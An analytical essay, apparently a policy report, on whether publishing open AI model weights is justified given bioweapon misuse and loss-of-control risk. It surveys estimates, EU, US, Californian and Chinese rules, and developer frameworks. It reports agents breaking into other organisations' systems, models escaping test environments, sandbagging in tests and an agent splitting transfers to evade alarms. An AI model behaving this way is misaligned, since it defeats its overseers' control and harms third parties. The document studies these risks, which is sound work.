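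Greenblatt wrote just after Anthropic's warning about Claude Opus 4. He thought other companies probably had, or soon would have, models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, and he asked what would happen if somebody published the weights of one.

He expects this would kill about 100,000 more people a year on average than if such models stayed closed and had good safeguards. Valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million, he puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Open weights would have to add roughly 0.1% to 1% to the world economy to offset that, and he doubts they would. If nothing else mattered, he would consider the release harmful.

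But Greenblatt worries much more about later AI systems that could do all human intellectual work. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity, averaged over good and bad outcomes. Open-weight models could lower these figures in two ways. Safety researchers outside the companies could fine-tune them freely, study versions that don't refuse requests, and examine their internal workings. The public and governments would also learn more about what AI can do. Greenblatt thinks these benefits probably outweigh the deaths, though he admits he does not fully justify this.

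He does not campaign for such releases, which he describes as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain reduction in a future risk. He also advises people who worry mainly about AI takeover not to campaign against them, since the releases probably help with that problem and open models have many supporters. He would still press companies to keep their safety promises, test their models properly and be honest about the results.

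### Where the 100,000 deaths come from

Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a very large pandemic. COVID-19 killed about 30 million people, and Greenblatt thinks open-weight models of this kind would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". A 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths is only 30,000 expected deaths a year. The chance would have to be more than 0.3% for pandemics of that size to account for 100,000.

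Greenblatt also allows for worse pandemics and for one attack inspiring others, which could close the gap. For example, a 0.15% yearly chance of 30 million deaths comes to 45,000 expected deaths a year, and a 0.02% yearly chance of 300 million deaths adds another 60,000. More than half of the total would then depend on an event with a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening each year, and nobody can estimate that chance with much confidence.

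A more detailed model in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives a lower figure. It estimates how many people could make a dangerous virus, how many of them would try, how many would escape detection, how often an attack would start an epidemic, and how many people would die. Righetti considered an AI system that helps plan attacks and enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. Without new precautions, the yearly chance of an epidemic started by one person or a very small group would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000. If AI also helped attackers find new viruses, expected deaths would reach 50,000.

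Righetti therefore expects a much larger increase in the chance of an epidemic than Greenblatt does, but far fewer deaths when one happens (2.5 million in his central estimate). He also leaves out states and larger terrorist groups. The 90% range for his estimate of 14,000 deaths is 1,200 to 305,000, so Greenblatt's figure is high but possible.

Surveys of experts give similar probabilities. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity about the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell back to 0.4% if the best models were also closed and well protected and companies that make DNA to order had to check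 their customers and orders. DNA checks would also work against someone using an open-weight model, so the part of the risk that comes from open weights is probably smaller than the full difference between 1.25% and 0.4%.

A laboratory trial later suggested that the models of mid-2025 were less helpful to amateurs than most forecasters had thought. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* (Parry, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those with AI models, 5.2% completed all three of the most important tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. When forecasters learned the result, their median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

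The trial suggests that a developer who relies on written tests may overestimate the deaths a release would cause. It does not contradict Greenblatt's figure, which applies only to models that significantly help amateurs. In 2025 he put the chance that OpenAI's o3 could do so at about 35%.

### How much safety would make up for the deaths

Greenblatt does not calculate how much a release would have to reduce the risk of AI takeover to offset the deaths. A rough calculation is possible using his estimates and a world population of 8.2 billion. It assumes that all expected deaths from advanced AI come from takeover, which slightly overstates takeover's share because he also includes other causes.

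The result depends on how dangerous one thinks advanced AI is, and informed people disagree widely about this. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The table therefore repeats the calculation for a sceptic who expects AI to kill 0.1% of humanity, on the same assumption that a takeover would kill two thirds of all people.

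| | Greenblatt | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of humanity killed | 20% | 0.1% |
| Expected deaths | 1.64 billion | 8.2 million |
| Chance of takeover | 30% | 0.15% |
| Share of this risk that a release must remove to offset one year's deaths | 1 in 16,400 | 1 in 82 |
| Chance of takeover after that reduction | 29.998% | 0.148% |
| Share it must remove to offset ten years' deaths | 1 in 1,640 | 1 in 8 |

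In both cases, the release has to lower the chance of takeover by about 0.002 percentage points to offset each year of deaths. If the risk of takeover is 30%, a popular research model could plausibly achieve this. If the risk is 0.15%, the same model would have to remove more than 1% of it for every year that terrorists could use the model. Published weights remain available, so the deaths would continue until defences against pandemics improved. The sceptic should therefore probably oppose the release, even though both people use the same estimate of deaths from bioweapons.

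The calculation counts only people alive today. Greenblatt also cares about humanity losing its influence over the future, so an even smaller reduction would be enough. With Righetti's 12,000 extra deaths instead of 100,000, the reduction could be about an eighth as large.

A similarly small increase in the chance of takeover would reverse the conclusion. Suppose that outside safety research lowers the chance of takeover by 0.003 percentage points, which saves about 160,000 lives in expectation, or 60,000 after subtracting one year's deaths from bioweapons. If the same weights also help people build dangerous systems sooner, and this raises the chance of takeover by 0.002 percentage points, the release causes about 100,000 more deaths in expectation. It would then result in a net loss of 40,000 lives.

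Nobody can measure a change of 0.002 percentage points in the chance of an unprecedented event. High estimates of takeover risk therefore make loss of control the most important part of the decision without establishing whether it favours or weighs against release. Greenblatt's conclusion depends on his judgement that open weights help safety more than they hurt it.

### Where Greenblatt would stop

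That judgement changes for more capable models. Greenblatt thinks that publishing weights will probably be harmful once a model reaches either of two levels:

- It makes AI developers' algorithms improve about 1.5 times faster, so that a year's progress takes eight months.
- It is capable of autonomous replication and can adapt to obstacles.

He doesn't explain these limits in detail, but they fit the rest of his argument. An open-weight model below them is mostly something for people to study. A model that can replicate could itself escape control, and one that speeds up AI research gives everyone less time to make the next generation safe.

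Counting loss of control therefore moves Greenblatt's release threshold in both directions, as four imaginary models show.

| What the model can do | Assessor who counts only misuse | Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| Neither help amateurs make bioweapons nor replicate | Publish | Release is beneficial |
| Help amateurs make bioweapons, but not replicate | Withhold | Release is probably beneficial, but costs many lives |
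| Replicate, but not help with weapons | Publish | Release is probably harmful |
| Both | Withhold | Release is probably harmful |

He expects release to become more clearly harmful when models can speed up research on new bioweapons, though he is less sure of this limit than of the one for AI research. He would also oppose releases that reveal important new training methods to rivals. If researchers largely solved misalignment, he might support publishing very capable models, depending on how well people could defend themselves against bioweapons.

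Some people would oppose releases early, while they are still fairly harmless, to set a precedent for later ones. Greenblatt rejects this because it means campaigning hard for a demand one only half believes in. He also guesses that big companies and governments would not want to publish models above his limits, which makes campaigning against such releases less necessary. This is one of the weaker parts of his argument, since a company can gain commercially from giving a model away, and he admits as much. A developer might also underestimate how capable its model is, especially if the model deliberately does badly in tests.

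Greenblatt attaches two conditions to his view of the second model in the table. He says developers should remove virology texts from the training data, which he thinks might cut the risk to a half or a third, and should argue publicly for stricter checks on DNA orders, which could remove most of it. Filtering is especially worthwhile here because it barely hinders safety research, since someone studying how a model deceives its overseers does not need a model trained on how to grow viruses.

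### What researchers do with the weights

The argument requires open weights to be useful for research on loss of control in particular. The strongest candidate is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. In 2024, for example, Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a set of tools that break down the internal activity of its open-weight Gemma models into parts that people can often understand. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) expect such tools to help safety research significantly in the long term. The online post *Some thoughts on open-source AI* likewise calls open source key to progress on interpretability, although its author fears that attackers will eventually gain far more from open models than defenders will.

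Open weights also helped researchers in 2025 study why models trained to write insecure code can turn malicious on other subjects. They compared the internal activity of small open-weight models before and after similar training. They found a pattern linked to the bad behaviour, and removing it made the models misbehave less. Customers of a company's fine-tuning service can repeat the training, but they would need the weights to examine the model's internal activity.

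Other work tries to make open-weight models safer. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Stephen Casper estimated that careful selection of training data makes a model's safeguards about ten times harder to undo. But current methods still withstand very little hostile fine-tuning, at most a couple of hundred steps. In 2026 Anthropic and the company AE Studio published research on training models in separate modules for the same purpose. Researchers need the weights to test such methods, because they have to attack the model as a downloader would. However, much of this work solves a problem that open release creates, so it is a weaker reason for releasing weights than research that would also make closed models safer.

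François and colleagues make a wider case for openness, based on a meeting of more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists that Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024. They argue that outsiders can check open models, and that people who build products on these models can choose their own safety tools and avoid unexpected changes to the model. Such changes also affect researchers, who cannot repeat an experiment if a company has replaced the model.

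The Columbia group, however, concentrated on child safety, harmful content, discrimination, privacy and simple attacks on models, and did not list loss of control. Its discussion of AI agents comes closest to the subject. An agent with access to a bank account might move $30,000 in three transfers of $9,999, each too small to trigger an alarm, at an hour when few people are watching. François and colleagues conclude that safety checks must consider sequences of actions as well as single ones. Open tools for checking sequences would be useful against an agent that was evading its overseers, but developers can publish them without publishing the weights of a powerful model.

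Researchers may also not need the largest models. In mid-2025, safety researchers seemed to make little use of DeepSeek's biggest models and a lot of use of much smaller ones, which are cheaper to run. If so, developers could keep most of the research benefit by publishing only small models, until those also became dangerous. It is plausible that some dangerous behaviour appears only in larger models and that better software is making them easier to study, but this supports publishing a few large models for research much more than it supports publishing every one.

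### Access without publication

Companies could also give researchers what they need without publishing model weights, as Seger and colleagues proposed in 2023. Greenblatt agrees that better access for safety researchers would make the benefits of open weights "substantially lower". A company could let approved researchers fine-tune a closed model, use a version that doesn't refuse requests and record the model's internal activity, all on the company's computers. If this provided 90% of the research benefit, publication would be justified only if the remaining 10%, plus any gain in public awareness, outweighed 100,000 deaths a year.

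The main reply is that companies decide who gets such access and can withdraw it. They may turn down a researcher who wants to investigate something embarrassing, and a student with a new idea may not know whom to ask. Nobody needs permission to study a downloaded model. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) also expects academic research to do better if open models flourish, but complains that commercial interests drive much of the debate about them.

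This reply is strong as long as outsiders' access to closed models remains poor, but companies can choose to improve it. Greenblatt's argument also depends partly on companies and governments failing to act well. He writes that accepting the deaths probably would not make sense if they handled the coming risks competently. A developer that can give outsiders good access to its closed model therefore has little reason to use his argument to justify publishing a dangerous model.

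Public awareness is also a fairly weak reason for open release. People can see what a model does by using it as a closed service. The 2026 event that most clearly showed the danger of loss of control took place in OpenAI's own systems, and the UN panel could describe it without anyone publishing the agents' weights.

### Whether open models speed up dangerous systems

Open weights help people who want more capable AI as much as they help safety researchers. Greenblatt expects outsiders to use them to advance AI in general, which he considers probably harmful. The post *Sometimes people say releasing model weights is bad because it hastens the time to AGI* argues that this effect has been small, because companies such as Meta did not reveal very interesting ideas about design or training when they released their weights. This argument is weaker for a company that has made a real discovery,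 since rivals can work out part of a model's design and training from its weights.

On the other hand, Greenblatt says free models might reduce the profits of the biggest AI companies, which would then attract less investment and develop new systems more slowly. He calls this speculative. The effect would depend on who releases the model, because a company that spends billions on a model and then gives it away has added to the investment in AI.

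A better argument for a net benefit is that far fewer people work on safety than on making AI more capable. If 100 people work on safety and 10,000 on capabilities, and open weights bring 50 new people into each field, safety research grows by half and capabilities research by 0.5%. However, many more than 50 newcomers would probably choose capabilities, because most of the jobs and money are there. If 5,000 did, both fields would grow by half and safety would gain no relative advantage.

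### Long-term risk and concentrated power

Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, support open release more generally. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that performs very well on a wide range of intellectual tasks, and they warn that all discussion of it is "highly speculative". They think openness makes AGI less likely to wipe out humanity because more scientists can work on making AI behave as its developers intend, outsiders can notice failures early and raise the alarm, and the public can use open systems to monitor closed ones.

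The first reason is much the same as Greenblatt's. Early warnings help only if developers respond to them, and open models can serve as monitors only if they are good enough to understand what the closed ones are doing.

Eiras and colleagues add that nobody could contain an uncontrollable AGI, so it would hardly matter whether its weights were public. This might be true of an extremely powerful system, but people can still stop the much less capable ones that will come first. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026), relays a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told journalists the company had permanently deactivated the model behind the 2026 break-ins. OpenAI could not have done this to copies that other people had downloaded.

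Eiras and colleagues, unlike Greenblatt, set no level of capability at which release becomes harmful. They want governments to regulate improper uses of AI and leave open development alone. This position is easier to defend if open models add little to misuse, as Eiras and colleagues believed in 2024. They wrote that there was no evidence that AI could discover new security flaws, but in 2026 Z.AI delayed an open release because its model was so good at finding them.

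Their other main argument is that if developers learn to make AGI do exactly what they want, a company or government that kept such a system to itself would have unprecedented power. Its interests might differ greatly from everyone else's. If the weights were public, regulators could use the system to check companies, and consumers could use it to protect themselves.

A system that faithfully obeys one company is not out of control, so an assessor would have to count this benefit separately. It would matter even to someone who thought AI takeover was impossible. But publishing weights gives everyone the same model without giving them the same computing power. If a company can run 100,000 copies and a regulator only 100, the company still has a large advantage.

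Technology companies used a similar argument in July 2026, when some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. According to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Fortune*, 25 companies, including Nvidia and Palantir, signed an open letter supporting open weights. In the letter, which Microsoft (2026) published, they warn that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure" and leaves critical technology in few hands. They also argue that a large community can examine open models, find their weaknesses and develop safeguards, as has happened with open-source software.

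Mowshowitz objects that the comparison with software mostly fails. Programmers can read a program's code, find the faulty line and correct it. A model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read this way, and interpretability research is still far from making that possible. People can find faults by testing an open-weight model, but correcting them is much harder.

In a statement that month, Anthropic declined to support the letter's claims about safety. It called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and opposed a ban, but thought it at least as likely that openness would make safeguards harder to develop. It was especially worried about biology, where an attacker might work quickly and a defence might take years. It proposed testing all sufficiently capable models before release, including for alignment, and using the results to decide whether to release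 them. Anthropic sells closed models and Nvidia sells chips to people who run open ones, so both have a commercial interest in the debate.

The programmer known as antirez takes seriously the possibility that AI will escape human control, but sees the main danger in a few chief executives making decisions for all of humanity without legitimate authority. That is a good argument for public oversight of AI companies, but a less convincing one for leaving them free to publish, because publishing a very capable model is also an irreversible decision that one company makes for everyone. Greenblatt calls the release of a model that could help amateurs make bioweapons "unilateral and aggressive", even though he thinks it might do more good than harm. He would make an exception if an impartial and legitimate body, such as a well-informed citizens' assembly, made the decision.

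## What laws and developers' policies require before weights are released

Neither the European Union nor the United States requires developers to get permission before they publish a model's weights. The EU comes closest to requiring developers to assess loss of control before release, and under its rules an unacceptable result should stop the release. But developers largely decide which results are unacceptable.

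### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which roughly means models as capable as the most advanced ones. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ basic calculations, or floating-point operations (FLOP). A company can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below that threshold. Open-source models are normally exempt from some paperwork, but not if they carry systemic risk. Offering weights for download in the EU counts as placing the model on the market, just as selling access does.

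Companies with such models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, which the European Commission says include loss of control over the model. Independent experts set out one way to do this in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show that it meets its duties by other adequate means.

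The code defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", in the text that the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. This is broader than the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, since a model that its operators could not shut down for an hour might qualify. Signatories go through four steps before they place a model on the market:

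1. They identify the risks. Four are compulsory: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A signatory cannot drop loss of control because it finds the idea speculative.
2. They analyse each risk by writing scenarios, testing the model's abilities and tendencies, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a word such as "moderate".
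3. They decide whether each risk is acceptable. For the four compulsory risks, they must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and add a safety margin.
4. They go ahead only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise they hold the model back, restrict it or add safeguards, and then assess it again.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that signatories must repeat the process until every identified risk is acceptable, so a model that is useless for making weapons could still fail because of its autonomy.

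The code does not specify how much autonomy is too much. Suppose two signatories each have a model that scores 60 on the same test of autonomy. One has set its limit at 50 and the other at 80, and each can give reasons for its choice. The first must withhold its model and the second may publish its own, unless the Commission intervenes.

The code has no separate limit for open-weight models, but several of its rules make open release harder. Safeguards must withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, to a degree that suits how the company distributes the model. Signatories must also consider versions of the model with few or no safeguards. A company that finds a closed model acceptable only because it can monitor it and switch it off cannot use that argument to publish the weights. In practice, the code therefore sets a stricter limit on loss of control for some open releases, which Concordia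 AI and Z.AI's framework does not clearly do.

Other rules favour openness. Signatories must give independent evaluators access to their models, and publishing the weights is one accepted way to do so. The duty to protect weights from theft ends when a company publishes them, and it never applies to a model less capable than one that anyone can already download.

If a signatory finds an unacceptable risk after release, it may have to withdraw or recall the model, which it cannot do with downloaded copies.

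### Reference models and modified copies

Signatories to the code can skip outside evaluation and some reporting for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, but they must still assess the new model themselves. The earlier model must either have been on the market before the code was published in July 2025 or have passed the full assessment. The signatory must also know the earlier model well, including its design and safeguards, and have no other reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable.

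The new model must score no higher on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, except for minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. Its safeguards also matter. Suppose a company accepted the risk of a closed model that scores 60 for autonomy because it could watch what the model did. A new model that scores 58 would probably not qualify if the company planned to publish its weights.

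A rival's open-weight model is also a doubtful reference, because its weights alone may not show enough about how the rival trained it. Under the concept of marginal risk in NTIA's report, by contrast, any comparable model already in circulation counts in favour of release.

The EU requires much less of people who modify a model after downloading it. The European Commission treats them as providers only if they use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold would be 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far more than fine-tuning on a few thousand examples would use. Even those who exceed the threshold mainly have to document their changes.

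Exempting modifications that use little computing power spares hospitals and small companies a great deal of work. But the exemption applies however much the model's behaviour changes, so somebody who uses little computing power to train away a model's safeguards has no duty to assess loss of control. The original developer has to anticipate such changes before publishing the weights.

### Who has signed, and what the EU has enforced

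Signatories of the code include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Mistral AI and OpenAI both publish some of their models' weights, so the code affects open-weight developers as well as closed services. Meta refused to sign in 2025, as PPC Land reported. By February 2026 the code had 28 signatories, but DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the main Chinese publishers of open weights, had not signed. The AI Act still applies to companies that have not signed if they place models on the EU market.

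Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before these powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had called for 100 people in the Commission's AI safety unit. They had assumed the duties would fall on 5 to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years.

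According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for companies whose models carry systemic risk. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received the requests.

The AI Office has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Office considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

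Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape while a company is still testing them. Huxiu explains that this is in doubt because the duties depend on placing a model on the market, and the Act's definition excludes models that companies use only for research before then. Publishing weights clearly counts as placing a model on the market, but the Act may not cover an agent that escapes during the tests meant to show whether its weights are safe to publish.

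Companies that placed an open-weight model on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and people can keep downloading the model in the meantime.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days of discovering them. These incidents include loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no one is injured, when the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers can report only the incidents they discover, and the developer of an open-weight model may never learn what a downloaded copy did.

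The law also applies before release. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, and must summarise the results of their assessments when they deploy a new frontier model. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A model could contribute by, for example, helping to make weapons, committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Large developers therefore have to consider at least the most severe cases of loss of control.

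SB 53 applies to open-weight developers because its definition of deployment includes letting others copy or modify a model. It covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, and its fuller duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Later training counts towards the compute total, so the law applies if a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the original training and 3 × 10²⁵ to improve the model, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. Someone who downloads a model and fine-tunes it with a small amount of compute does not become a frontier developer.

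California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but it does not forbid a developer to publish a model that fails the developer's own assessment. A company would therefore break the law by publishing the weights of a model above a certain level of autonomy only if it had promised to withhold them. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

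### China's guidance

China's official AI Safety Governance Framework, which is separate from the similarly named framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, reached version 3.0 in September 2026. Version 2.0, from September 2025, already warned that future AI systems might obtain resources, copy themselves and compete with people for control. It also warned that flaws in open-source models could spread to the products built on them, and that criminals could adapt such models. Version 2.0 was guidance rather than law, and did not specify a test result that would stop a developer from publishing weights.

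### The US federal debate

The Trump administration has set up a voluntary safety review for AI models but has disclosed little about it. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) writes that the review apparently excludes open-weight models, both American and Chinese. He attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, an industry group. They were opposing a different proposal, which would restrict Chinese open models because their developers had allegedly trained them on the outputs of closed American ones. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also opposed such restrictions in August and wanted the government to remove obstacles for American open models instead (Fortune, 2026).

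MacCarthy agrees that a ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but thinks they should go through the same review as closed ones. He cites Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which reached the internet during a cybersecurity test because an outside testing company had set up the environment wrongly, and altered another company's internal systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that plan should exempt it from the review. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, according to cybersecurity researchers, though it did not enter anyone else's systems.

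Reviewing an open-weight model before release can reduce the risk of loss of control, even though people can strip out the model's safeguards afterwards. Many people will run the model more or less as it comes, so a review that catches it breaking out of a test environment would protect them, even if it did nothing about criminals who modify it. A common objection is that removable safeguards make such a review pointless. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, for instance by fine-tuning them, but this understates the difference, since the company that runs a closed model can notice the attempt and close the account.

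MacCarthy also wants the government to ban models that fail. He accepts that copies would still exist, but points out that most companies get weights from sites such as Hugging Face and run large models on rented servers, both of which US law can regulate. Models obtained and run abroad are harder to control, so he suggests that the United States seek China's cooperation. Excluding open models from its own review gives the United States less to bargain with.

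### Meta's change of policy

Developers' policies matter more where the law lets developers set their own limits. Meta's first policy, the *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Its successor, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* of April 2026, adds loss of control.

Meta's new framework makes it easier for a model to get a high risk rating but weakens the consequences. Meta previously asked mainly whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and now asks whether it could "substantially contribute" to one. Under the old framework, a high rating meant "Do not release" and a critical rating meant "Stop". Meta may now proceed in both cases if it has shown that safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

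For loss of control, Meta focuses on two failures: losing the ability to evaluate a model before deployment, and losing the ability to monitor it in operation. It starts with fairly simple tests of whether the model can complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more, and whether it can do a hidden side task while also doing its main task well. A model that passes either test moves on to harder ones, such as doing the work of a senior research engineer or evading a monitor without detection. Meta also sets example limits on harmful tendencies, such as the undemanding standard that a model with these abilities should score at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure.

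A high rating in any of the three areas can therefore block publication, at least until Meta has adequate safeguards. This could affect open releases much more than closed ones. Meta's planned measures against loss of control include systems that detect dangerous behaviour, which a company can run on its own service but cannot make downloaders use. Yet the framework states that loss of control may occur "with similar probability" under any type of deployment, including use inside the company. It does not explain how Meta would monitor a model after publishing its weights.

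The framework is weakest on autonomous replication, the ability that would probably matter most after an open release. Meta lists replication and a model's theft of its own weights as "emerging" concerns that need more research before it can test for them properly, and it sets no threshold for either. A model that could keep copies of itself running might receive a high rating if it also did well on the tests of evading monitors, but replication alone would not trigger one.

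Meta has already applied the new categories. AllMind's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* reports that Meta found no evidence that the original Muse Spark had the autonomy to pose a loss-of-control risk. In August, Meta promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). The break-in during the test of Muse Spark 1.1 gives Meta a strong reason to repeat the assessment before it does so. The break-in does not disprove the finding about the original model, because Muse Spark 1.1 may be more capable and somebody else's mistake had connected it to the internet.

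### Thinking Machines and other developers

Thinking Machines, a company led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, published the weights of its first model, Inkling, in July 2026, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* presents misuse as the main danger and proposes releasing models in stages, first as a monitored service, then for fine-tuning on the company's computers, and finally, if the evidence supports it, as open weights.

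Thinking Machines nevertheless had outsiders test Inkling for loss of control. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested, while three other organisations examined misuse and the treatment of vulnerable users. None found that Inkling would meaningfully add to the risk from existing open-weight models, or that its safeguards were meaningfully weaker than those of such models. The company also fine-tuned a version to comply with harmful requests, but it reports results only for weapons and cyberattacks. It describes no attempt to make the model better at acting alone or escaping oversight.

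Thinking Machines judged Inkling mainly by comparing it with models already available, so a worrying result from Apollo Research might not have stopped the release if other open-weight models behaved just as badly. The company calls its post "not a complete release standard". It has not yet decided what evidence would make it pause, but plans to publish stop conditions later.

Other developers' policies vary widely. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) lists safety frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.AI or Alibaba. Z.AI has since written one with Concordia AI. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which it applied to gpt-oss, lists autonomous replication only as a subject for research. The table shows which results could block an open release under each policy.

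| Developer and policy | Results that can block publication | Where the policy is silent or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2025 | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | Loss of control |
| Meta, 2026 | The same, plus failures of evaluation or monitoring, unless safeguards are adequate | No threshold for autonomous replication |
| Thinking Machines, 2026 | None fixed yet | No stop conditions, for misuse or loss of control |
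| OpenAI, 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement, unless safeguards are adequate | No threshold for autonomous replication |
| Z.AI with Concordia AI, 2026 | Misuse and accidents; any red line in the companion framework, including loss of control | Loss of control is not among the risks assessed for open release |
| DeepSeek and Alibaba, as of November 2025 | None published | No framework listed |

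## Does releasing weights make loss of control more likely?

Concordia AI and Z.AI left loss of control out of their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* because they saw no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases the risk. Raman and colleagues wanted an extra safety margin for open release, and applied it to autonomy as well as weapons. Which approach is right depends largely on how publishing weights affects the risk, and most of the evidence on that is indirect.

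Publishing weights could make loss of control more likely by making AI systems more likely to act against people's intentions, or harder to stop once they do. The second effect would be enough on its own, because loss of control by definition means that people can regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. If a company notices a misbehaving agent and switches it off an hour later, that is an incident but not a loss of control.

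### Open and closed models in the same tests

One approach is to put open and closed models in the same situations and see which behave worse. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, collected data of this kind, though their aim was to predict which models are prone to loss of control. They divided the problem into three factors:

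- *misaligned motive*, such as a tendency to protect itself, seek power or favour AI over people
- *harm-enabling capability*, which covers working alone, hacking and knowledge of weapons
- *monitoring evasion*, which ranges from noticing a monitor to deceiving or sabotaging it

The team measured 13 aspects of these factors with 29 tasks, scored each from 0 to 1, and averaged the results for each factor. They then multiplied the averages:

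loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion

The total is the product of the factor scores, so a model that scores near zero on any factor gets a low total, however high its other scores are. The 13 models' totals ranged from 0.06 to 0.17. These look more reassuring than they should, because multiplying fractions produces a smaller number. A model that scored 0.55 on every factor would get a total of 0.17.

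To check whether the score predicts anything, the team ran each model through 400 simulated cases. In each case, the model acted as an agent with ordinary software tools and had a chance to do something harmful, such as shutting down a rival program or hiding a copy of secret files. It failed only if it did the harmful thing and got past a monitor, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Models with higher scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 0.95.

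Ten of the models were open-weight and three were closed: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 failed comparatively rarely, while Gemini 3 Pro, which was about as capable, failed more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was good at recognising its situation but much less prone to act against a monitor. Huang and colleagues suggest that such differences come largely from how developers train their models. They draw no conclusion about open and closed models as groups, and three closed models from three companies would be too few to support one.

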